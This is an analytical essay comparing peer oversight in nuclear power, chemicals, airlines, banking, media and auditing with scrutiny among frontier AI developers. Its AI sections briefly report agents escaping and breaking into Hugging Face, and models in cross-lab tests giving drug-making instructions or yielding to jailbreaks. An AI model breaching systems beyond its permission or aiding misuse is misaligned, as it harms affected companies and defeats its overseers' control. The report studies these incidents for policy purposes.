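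Later assessments are favourable but cannot isolate INPO's contribution. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits two decades of improvement to INPO, the NRC, a change in the NRC's methods and the utilities' own culture, all at work at the same time. INPO and the NRC also failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

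INPO keeps its grades secret, but the NRC sorts every reactor into one of five performance categories and publishes the results. Reactors in the fifth category must shut down. In its 2026 announcement, the NRC named the plants that needed closer attention, such as Hope Creek in New Jersey, and reported none in the third or fourth category.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive.

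In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the yearly reports on toxic emissions that US law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

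Firms that joined started out dirtier than others in their sectors. Dirtier plants usually have the easiest improvements still to make, but even after the analysis accounted for that, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself before and after joining or leaving. King and Lenox therefore put less weight on members' slower improvement than on the finding that they did not improve faster.

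The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. Their models explain little of the year-to-year variation, and members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also measured only emissions, and the programme might have done better on accidents.

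Responsible Care used shame too. The association held thousands of meetings at which members could exchange information and press those that lagged behind, and it regarded reputation as its most effective means of pressure. It had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code. One board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Both industries therefore used peer pressure among executives, so it cannot explain why one did better.

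The result is more worrying given Barnett and King's finding that accidents at one firm stopped lowering other firms' share prices once Responsible Care began. If the programme caused that change, it protected members' reputations without making them cleaner than their competitors. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to identify the bad firms when all of them display the same membership. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists related problems: poor performers join to hide their records, members stop trying after they join, and non-members get the benefits for free.

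The industry changed the programme under criticism. Its spokesman Terry Yosie responded to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited this research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King also concluded that effective programmes tend to combine impartial checks with a threat from regulators or campaigners. Certification confirms that a firm has procedures, but a firm can follow its procedures and still pollute.

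### What separated the two

King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better. It had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC backed it. INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a firm is doing and gain nothing from shielding or harming it.

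| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a firm | INPO, with engineers from other plants | The firm itself | The firm itself, some outside testers, occasionally a rival |
| Cost of doing badly | Shame, dearer insurance, a call to the regulator | Shame | No agreed penalty |
| Regulator's last resort | Closing the plant | Enforcing pollution law, outside the programme | In the US, no licence to withdraw |
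| Competition between members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| What outsiders can check | The NRC's public categories | Yearly emissions from each plant | What developers and testers publish |

Like the utilities, AI developers are few and fear one another's accidents, but they compete much more like the chemical makers. A utility that lent engineers to a distant plant gave away no competitive advantage because the two served different customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI.

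### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's models. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the tests could measure how the models themselves behaved.

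OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to persuade them to break them. They resisted "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests meant to provoke invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

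This is a far more specific account of a rival's weaknesses than the executives' attacks of 2026, but it depended little on commercial ties. The companies have none with each other, and consent and a modest amount of technical help were enough to make the testing possible. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing.

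The effect of the tests is harder to judge. By OpenAI's account the models were already public, so a bad result could not have delayed a launch, although Goldman describes the companies as testing each other's models before release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which came out three weeks before the results, improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. It also wrote that those weaknesses largely matched its existing research priorities. Outsiders cannot tell from the published results whether OpenAI would have made the same improvements without Anthropic's criticism. Running the same tests on each new generation of models would at least show whether the weaknesses persisted.

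### Conditions set by a host

A cloud company that sells a developer's model has something closer to INPO's power, because it can refuse to offer the model until the developer addresses its concerns. Microsoft began hosting Grok 3 in May 2025. After the antisemitic posts in July, it was slower to offer Grok 4. Tom Warren reported in The Verge that August that Grok 4 had done badly in Microsoft's safety tests and that only selected customers could try it. Microsoft made the model generally available to cloud customers in late September, almost three months after xAI released it.

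Outsiders can see the delay, and it fits the idea that a partner acts on concerns it does not raise in public. The effect of the delay is much less clear. xAI may have altered the model, Microsoft may have decided that its own content filters were sufficient, or the two may have spent part of the time on ordinary engineering. Only the first would be a change in xAI's behaviour. Anyone could use Grok 4 on X or through xAI throughout those months, so the check protected only Microsoft's business customers.

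Hosts also have a financial reason to carry a popular model, because customers who cannot find it may go to a competitor. If three cloud companies offer the same model, a threat from one of them to drop it gives that company little leverage over the developer unless the other two would drop it too.

### Private channels between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, is the closest thing AI has to a permanent forum for this kind of exchange. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it brings together several of the companies with the largest ties to one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to share information on threats, worrying capabilities, and model weaknesses such as new jailbreaks. A year later, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* described a working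 system that covers chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber dangers. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that the Forum keeps this channel private while publishing other material on its website.

Sharing a jailbreak helps a rival defend itself, but it does not tell the rival that it has behaved badly. None of the three categories covers a broken promise or a skipped test. Unlike INPO, the Forum does not include grading members among its stated tasks, which are to identify good practice, support research and pass on information. An outsider can confirm that the channel exists, but not that any member has changed a model because of information received through it.

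After OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, other developers soon found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The sharing agreement was by then more than a year old. OpenAI's public admission seems to have prompted a search that the private channel had not, though the members may have exchanged warnings that never became public.

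Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists its likely tasks as supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, specifying how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join in the first round.

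The planned body would thus have the outside checks that Responsible Care lacked at first, but it might still lack a regulator's backing. Its founders have reportedly modelled it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). However, brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which a government agency supervises. The AI companies intend to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer that disliked the new body's verdict could presumably leave.

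### The cryptography statement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and promised to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), both had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in urging everyone to make the same move.

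Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the companies' statement rare. Both were competing for investors and for credit in mathematics at the time, and either could have tried to claim the discovery for itself. They held back together, which is good evidence that two developers can coordinate on a danger despite a bitter feud.

It is weaker evidence of pressure. The flaw lay in old mathematics, so neither company had a failure of its own to answer for. The companies have not described their exchanges, and the government's involvement may explain their restraint better than any request one made of the other. They are also keeping the discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long each company knew before it acted, or whether one had to persuade the other to wait.

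### Secrecy and candour

Private pressure can make a company safer, but customers, legislators and smaller developers learn nothing from it. They cannot avoid a product they do not know is dangerous, and may take silence as a sign that it is safe. Regulators do not necessarily learn more. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public found out about the recent escapes by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that the agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

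Defenders of confidentiality reply that people admit mistakes only if the admission will not be used against them. INPO made this argument when the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. INPO said utility staff would be less frank if their words might appear in a newspaper. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could keep the reports secret. Frontier Model Forum (2026) similarly argues that AI developers need clearer legal protection before they will share more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has compared the companies' talks on safety to decades of cooperation between competing airlines. He said the talks should not wait for an exemption from competition law, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

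A company that publicly attacks a rival may also lose its private influence over that rival. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, told former colleagues that it is hard to lead by example "when you have alienated the people you are trying to influence", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. This is one former employee's opinion, but a safety team that wants a rival to keep talking to it does face a choice between public criticism and private influence.

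The value of confidential reporting depends on how many of the reported problems get fixed. Suppose engineers would report 80 of every 100 near misses in confidence, but only 20 if the public could read the reports. If companies fixed one in ten of the problems reported confidentially and three in four of those made public, confidential reporting would lead to 8 fixes and public reporting to 15. If a regulator could also see the confidential reports, and this raised the share of those problems that companies fixed to one in two, confidential reporting would lead to 40 fixes. The nuclear industry is close to the case with a regulator, and frontier AI in the United States is closer to the case without one.

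Aviation combines private reporting with public disclosure. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes their names and publishes what they describe. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting so that lessons would reach other companies and countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident would often reveal whose it was.

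## Evidence from other concentrated industries

For decades, economists have studied how firms treat competitors they repeatedly encounter and companies that pay them. Most of this work concerns prices, which are easy to record but very different from public criticism. A few studies are more relevant because they examine what a firm published about a company it did business with. In one case, large competitors had to judge the quality of each other's work.

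### Airline fares

In a 1994 article, *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, William Evans and Ioannis Kessides tested whether airlines that meet on many routes charge more. They used the details that US airlines give the government on a tenth of their domestic tickets. For each pair of airlines, they counted the routes that both served. They then measured the average contact on a route by averaging the counts for all the pairs of airlines flying it. For example, if three airlines fly between two cities, and the three pairs share 600, 300 and 150 routes nationwide, the average contact on that route is 350.

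Evans and Kessides followed the 1,000 largest airline routes and compared each route with itself over time, so permanent features such as distance could not distort the result. They found that an increase in contact from a fairly low level (the 25th percentile) to a fairly high one (the 75th) raised fares by about 5%.

Evans and Kessides's method can't rule out events that change contact and fares together. If demand on a route falls and a small airline leaves, average contact may rise because the remaining airlines are large, and fares may rise because there is one fewer competitor. Ciliberto and Williams (2010) addressed this problem in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, a working paper published in a journal in 2014, by using data on airport gates. The gates an airline holds affect where it can fly, but leases often last more than ten years, so its holdings can't change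 quickly when demand does. When Ciliberto and Williams used only the variation in contact predicted by gate holdings, an increase of the size Evans and Kessides had considered raised fares by about 6.5%, or 8.5% when they excluded routes served by a single airline.

The method fails if gates affect fares in another way, for instance by keeping new airlines out of an airport. This is a real worry because the same two economists had found that limited access to gates explains about half of the extra amount airlines charge at their hubs.

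They also estimated how closely each pair of airlines coordinated, on a scale from 0, where each sets fares for its own profit alone, to 1, where the two set fares as one company would. If m is the number of routes the pair shares, in thousands, their estimate is

coordination = e^(−3.145 + 6.006m) / (1 + e^(−3.145 + 6.006m))

| Pair of airlines, early 2007 | Routes in common | Estimated coordination |
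|---|---|---|
| American and JetBlue | 84 | 0.07 |
| Delta and AirTran | 455 | 0.40 |
| American and Delta | 855 | 0.88 |
| Delta and US Airways | 1,150 | 0.98 |

Extra contact mattered most in the middle of this range. Airlines that already coordinated almost perfectly had little left to gain from competing on more of the same routes. If criticism between AI companies worked the same way, a new contract between two firms with few dealings could change their behaviour more than a further $10 billion in deals between Google and Anthropic.

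A later study, *Tacit Collusion and Price Dispersion in the Presence of Southwest Airlines* (Kim, Kim and Tan, 2021), covered 4,409 routes from 1993 to 2017. It also found that contact raised fares, especially the cheapest ones, but the effect disappeared on routes that Southwest served. Apparently, one competitor that doesn't join in can undo the restraint of the others. That might be even truer of criticism, because Southwest has to keep flying a route to hold fares down, whereas one AI company can inform the public about a failure by publishing the evidence once.

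*Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion* (Yan, 2024), an undergraduate thesis with data up to 2023, measured the gap between two airlines' fares on the same route, on the theory that colluding airlines charge similar prices. The gap was smaller for pairs with more contact across markets. But fierce competition can also push prices together, so a small gap is not clear evidence of collusion. Yan found no direct sign that mergers increased collusion among the airlines that had not merged, although pairs of one merged and one unmerged airline charged more similar fares.

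Some researchers have found that contact between rivals has no effect, or one that reverses as contact grows. Zhang and Round (2009) found that more contact between Chinese airlines from 2002 to 2004 did not raise fares. Baum and Korn (1999) found that pairs of Californian commuter airlines entered and left each other's routes more often as contact grew from a low level, and less often once it was high. European airlines followed a similar curve between 2002 and 2006. After one US merger increased contact across the industry, airlines began to limit the number of flights they offered, but the effect seemed to fade. Two AI companies that have only recently begun to do business with each other might therefore fight more for a while, before either has much to lose.

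The evidence on quality matters more for safety than the evidence on fares, but it is mixed. Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon found in 2009 that flights were late more often where airlines had more contact, so the airlines may have stopped competing on punctuality too. Will's finding of extra effort on customer service points the other way, but that effort showed up in spending and fewer mishandled bags, not in delays or complaints. Will also had data on only 17 airlines, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result.

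All these airlines met only as competitors, while Google and Anthropic are also supplier and customer. Early American mobile phone companies are a closer comparison. The government licensed two companies in each city, and some pairs that competed in one city jointly owned a licence in another. Philip Parker and Lars-Hendrik Röller reported in 1997 that joint ownership and competing in several of the same cities both helped explain why prices were higher than expected with two competing firms. Partnership in one city therefore seems to have weakened competition in another. The argument about AI ties depends on a similar effect, although this evidence concerns prices.

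### Airlines with the same shareholders

Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard similarly own shares in most big American airlines, and economists disagree about whether this raises fares.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu argued in a 2018 article, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, that common ownership reduces competition. They began with the usual index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Two airlines with half the passengers each score 50² + 50², or 5,000, while a monopoly scores 10,000. They then added an amount for common ownership. If the same investors own both airlines in the same proportions, the addition is 2 × 50 × 50, or another 5,000, so the pair scores the same as a monopoly.

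Common ownership added more than ten times as much to measured concentration among US airlines as the 200-point increase that American regulators presumed likely to give firms more market power. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu followed routes from 2001 to 2014 and estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They found a similar link when they used only the changes in ownership that resulted from BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009. This is their best evidence of cause and effect, because BlackRock presumably did not make the purchase to influence fares on particular routes.

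The index can change even when ownership does not. If one of the two airlines grows to 80% of the passengers, the addition falls from 5,000 to 2 × 80 × 20, or 3,200, though every investor still holds the same shares. Market shares also respond to fares. In a 2022 article, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the parts of the index and found that its link with fares came from the market shares, not from the parts that measured ownership and control. That link also depended on assumptions about who controls an airline in bankruptcy, and several of the largest airlines were bankrupt at some point in those years. Pauline Kennedy, Daniel O'Brien (who had helped develop the theory behind the index) and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that they found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

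The re-analyses are more convincing than the original result, mainly because an effect of ownership should appear in the part of the measure that records ownership. But they do not settle the question for AI. A fund manager that owns a few percent of each airline has no airline of its own and little contact with the people who set fares. Microsoft sells both developers' models and supplies both with computing, so it has more ways to influence them and a stronger incentive to do so.

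### Carmakers and cleaner exhausts

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust fumes. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution sold as AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills.

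The companies' engineers met regularly to discuss this technology. According to the Commission, from 2009 to 2014 they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and how much of the fluid it would use on average. Each company then knew that the others would not try to win customers with cars much cleaner than the law required, though all of them had the technology to do better.

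| Company | Fine |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche | €502 million |
| BMW | €373 million |
| Daimler | None; it avoided about €727 million by reporting the cartel |

The Commission had never punished a cartel that only restricted technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up customers, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It also sent the companies a letter listing the joint work that raised no concern: standardising the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing software to control the dose. These projects helped every company make a working system, while the agreement on tank sizes limited how good that system would be.

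AI developers cooperate on safety in similar ways. A shared test for dangerous capabilities is like the standard filler neck. An understanding that nobody will test for more than two weeks before a release would be like the agreement on tanks. Outsiders would struggle to tell meetings about one from meetings about the other, since the same engineers might attend both.

The carmakers admitted their part in return for lower fines, so the agreement almost certainly existed. The case can't show how often technical partnerships lead to such agreements, because investigators hear mostly about the ones that somebody reports. Daimler reported this one, and it had a strong incentive to do so. This suggests that a firm will expose its partners if the reward is big enough, even when it shares the blame.

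American carmakers had faced a similar accusation half a century earlier. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on air pollution to delay devices that reduce it. The companies settled without admitting guilt, and the settlement barred them from agreeing to delay such devices or to restrict publicity about their research on them. Publicity matters because a company that advertises a cleaner engine implies that its competitors' engines are dirtier.

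### Analysts who rated their banks' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter organises the sale for a large fee. The same bank usually employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. An analyst who recommends against a company may annoy a client that could hire the bank again. In 1992, *The Wall Street Journal* quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo that described the bank's aim as a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

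*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) tested whether this pressure showed in what analysts published. It covered 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 recommendations to buy their shares in the first year, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other banks. It then compared each share's return with the average for companies of a similar size.

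| Return compared with similar-sized companies | Recommended by the underwriter | Recommended by another bank |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want help. Investors reacted less to their advice than to non-underwriters' advice, though the difference over the three days measured could be chance. A year later, the underwriters' choices had done 18.4 percentage points worse, or 15.5 points worse after adjusting for industry, company size and timing. The margin of error for the 18.4-point estimate runs from about 3 points to 34, so the direction is more certain than the size.

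To check whether underwriters simply had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of companies it had underwritten with its recommendations of companies underwritten by other banks. At 12 of the 14 largest banks, the shares underwritten by other banks did better. If the tie made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The same comparison would be useful in AI because it would show whether a company judges its partners more gently than it judges other companies.

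The analysts may still have been sincere. A company is likely to choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and an analyst who has spent months preparing a share sale may grow attached to the company. Either would produce the same pattern without anyone hiding an opinion. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals about this, and 23 of the 26 who replied blamed a deliberate conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are interesting because they reflect badly on their own profession, but this was a small opinion poll.

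Timing offers a better test. Patricia O'Brien, Maureen McNichols and Hsiou-Wei Lin reported in 2005 that analysts with banking ties were slower than others to downgrade a company and faster to upgrade it from "hold". General optimism about a client might explain some of this, but one would expect analysts who are reluctant to deliver bad news to deliver it late. An AI firm might similarly comment on a partner's failure only after newspapers and independent testers had made it widely known. A simple count of critical statements would miss that delay.

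Only three of the 360 recommendations that Michaely and Womack found told investors to sell, and none of the three came from an underwriter. Three is too few to prove anything about ties, but it does show that analysts without an underwriting tie were also reluctant to be negative, perhaps because they hoped for the company's business later. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, therefore counted the pressure to win future clients as well as to keep current ones. They found that analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable ratings, but that investors seemed to allow for this and were not systematically misled.

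Analysts differ from AI companies in two important ways. Their job is to publish opinions, so investors notice when one stops covering a company, whereas nobody expects Google to comment on every failure at Anthropic. Banks also don't compete with the companies their analysts rate, so they gain no customers when a client's shares fall, but an AI developer might gain some if a partner is disgraced.

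### Newspapers, advertisers and owners

Newspapers sell advertising to carmakers and also report on their safety failures. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues, examines American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Carmakers would like less coverage of a recall, but readers, some of whom own the car, would like more. The researchers found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

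A recall is the same event for every newspaper, so its seriousness cannot explain why some report it and others do not. Carmakers' choice of where to advertise is a more plausible source of bias. They presumably advertise most in newspapers read by many of their customers, who have the most reason to want news of a recall. This should increase coverage in those newspapers, so advertising may reduce coverage by more than estimated.

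Beattie and colleagues found that the reduction in coverage was greater for more serious defects. Competition with other newspapers for readers weakened the bias, while competition with websites for advertising strengthened it. They also found suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found in 2006 that three American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds whose managers had advertised in them. They found no such link at *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*.

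Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle studied ownership, a tie closer to an equity stake. News Corp owned both newspapers and the film studio 20th Century Fox, and Time Warner owned both magazines and Warner Bros. In a 2017 article, DellaVigna and Hermle tested whether critics at these publications were kinder to their owner's films. They matched critics and films to account for the possibility that a newspaper and a studio share the same taste. They found no bias, and could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, on a four-star scale, in every 13 reviews. The publications also did not avoid reviewing their owner's bad films.

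DellaVigna and Hermle's study of film reviews is the best evidence that a commercial tie need not affect public judgement at all. They attribute the lack of bias to the critics' reputations. A film critic signs each review, and readers can see the film or compare dozens of other reviews. A newspaper that leaves out a story about faulty brakes puts its reputation at much less risk, because most readers never find out what it left out.

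AI companies can keep quiet in the same way. If a company published a misleadingly favorable test of a partner's model, other researchers could repeat the test and embarrass the company, but they could not check a test it never published. Commercial ties might therefore have little effect on how accurate published tests are and a larger effect on which tests companies publish.

### Auditors who reviewed each other

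From 1977 until 2002, the large American firms that audited companies' accounts also checked each other, under a scheme run by the accountants' professional body. Every three years, each firm that audited public companies chose and paid another firm to examine its procedures and a sample of its work. By the late 1990s only five firms were big enough to audit most large companies, and these five generally reviewed each other.

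No large accounting firm ever failed a peer review. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, paid $7 million in June 2001 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company. Deloitte reviewed Andersen that same year. In November, Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and in December it went bankrupt. In early January 2002, Andersen announced that Deloitte had found its quality controls sound and had suggested some improvements. About a week later, Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron.

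A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice that June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing. Congress had meanwhile given a new regulator the job of inspecting public companies' auditors, and the regulator soon found deficient audits at all four remaining large firms.

Deloitte's report is weaker evidence of deliberate leniency than it seems, though it looks terrible in hindsight. Reviewers assessed a firm's general procedures, not each audit, and a firm with good procedures can still let an important client bully its partners. Under the scheme, a separate committee handled audits that were already the subject of a lawsuit or investigation, so a clean report was not an endorsement of the Enron audit.

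The long run of clean reports is stronger evidence. Suppose five firms had eight reviews each over the 25 years, and an honest reviewer would have failed a large firm one time in 20. The chance of 40 passes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. If an honest reviewer would have failed a large firm one time in ten, the chance would be about 1.5%. So either the large firms' procedures were consistently good or their reviewers were unwilling to fail them, and the new inspectors' findings make the first explanation harder to believe.

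Some smaller firms, by contrast, did receive bad reports. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that audit firms lost clients after a critical report and gained them after a clean one. In 2009, Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel used an insurer's records to show that review findings also helped predict which smaller firms would face negligence claims. Competitors can evidently judge each other usefully in a market with hundreds of firms. Peer review seems to have failed only among the largest firms, each of which knew that one of four others would soon review it.

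Peer review among the large audit firms is the closest match to frontier AI, because the reviewers were direct competitors with the expertise to find faults, and they published opinions on the quality of each other's work. Fear of retaliation could explain their leniency, but so could a shared reputation, since investors who lost faith in Andersen's audits might also have doubted those of Deloitte, its reviewer. The reviewer was also paid by the firm it reviewed, which may have encouraged leniency. Nobody has separated these motives for the large firms, and it isn't possible to do so because there are no failed reviews to compare.

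Reviewers at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised their peers, but the nuclear operators hardly competed with each other and the public never saw the grades. The auditors competed for the same clients and had to publish their conclusions. AI companies that reviewed each other in public would be in the auditors' position.

### How much of this applies to AI

Three of these studies give good evidence that a tie, or contact between two firms, caused the behaviour they measured. Ciliberto and Williams used a source of variation that airlines could not quickly change. The study that compared each bank with itself and the one that compared newspapers' coverage of recalls both controlled for much of what else could explain their results. The study of film critics is equally careful and found no effect. The carmaker and auditor cases are more dramatic but have no comparison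 group.

| Setting | Did the firms compete? | Was the outcome a public judgement? | How well does the evidence isolate the tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines that share routes | Yes | No, fares | Fairly well |
| Airlines that share owners | Yes | No, fares | Poorly, after the re-analyses |
| Carmakers' technical meetings | Yes | No, product quality | An admitted agreement, with no comparison group |
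| Analysts and banking clients | No | Yes | Fairly well |
| Newspapers and advertisers | No | Yes, on safety | Fairly well |
| Critics and their owners' films | No | Yes | Well, and no effect found |
| Large audit firms | Yes | Yes | Poorly |

The good evidence on public judgement comes from firms that did not compete with the company they judged, while the good evidence on competitors is about fares, not public judgement. Only the auditors were competitors who judged each other publicly, and their case is one of those where the cause is hardest to establish. The auditors also had to publish an opinion, whereas an AI company can stay silent.

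The missing combination could make the effect stronger or weaker. A competitor profits from criticism in a way that a newspaper does not, so a tie of the same value should silence it less often. On the other hand, most newspapers have many advertisers and could survive losing a large carmaker's advertising, while Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276 billion and could not easily replace Google's chips.

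Commercial ties therefore probably make AI companies somewhat less willing to publicise a partner's failures, especially when nobody would notice their silence. The size of this effect is unknown. A 5% rise in fares is worth billions of dollars to airlines, but AI companies make only a handful of critical statements a year, so a 5% fall in that number would be undetectable.

Even a large effect would be hard to measure. Suppose companies comment publicly on half of the serious failures at rivals they have no ties to, and on 35% of those at their partners. A researcher would need about 170 independent opportunities to comment in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Several companies can comment on the same failure, but their decisions are not independent, because each can see whether the others have spoken. Evans and Kessides had a thousand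 routes to compare, while the AI industry has had only a few dozen well-documented failures.

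## What AI firms said when a partner or rival failed

A few dozen failures are too few for good statistics, but single cases can still show which explanation fits. In the three cases below, all from 2026, SpaceX reconciled with Anthropic and became its landlord, Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In each case, companies also had reasons other than commercial ties to speak or keep quiet.

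### SpaceX and Anthropic

In February 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that Anthropic was "evil" and hated Western civilisation. On 6 May his company SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Musk now said that "nobody set off my evil detector" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

The two companies competed through Grok and Claude and had no known commercial tie before the lease. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* links the February attack to Anthropic's announcement that investors had valued it at $380 billion. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Vs Musk* describes how Musk accused Anthropic of hypocrisy and data theft the same month, after the company complained that three Chinese developers had copied Claude's abilities. None of these attacks concerned a safety failure, so the public lost no information about whether Claude was dangerous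 when Musk stopped.

The filing that Willison quotes puts the lease at $1.25 billion a month after a lower rate in May and June 2026, or about $44 billion over the remaining 35 months. Anthropic confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. But either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could count on only about $3.75 billion at any time.

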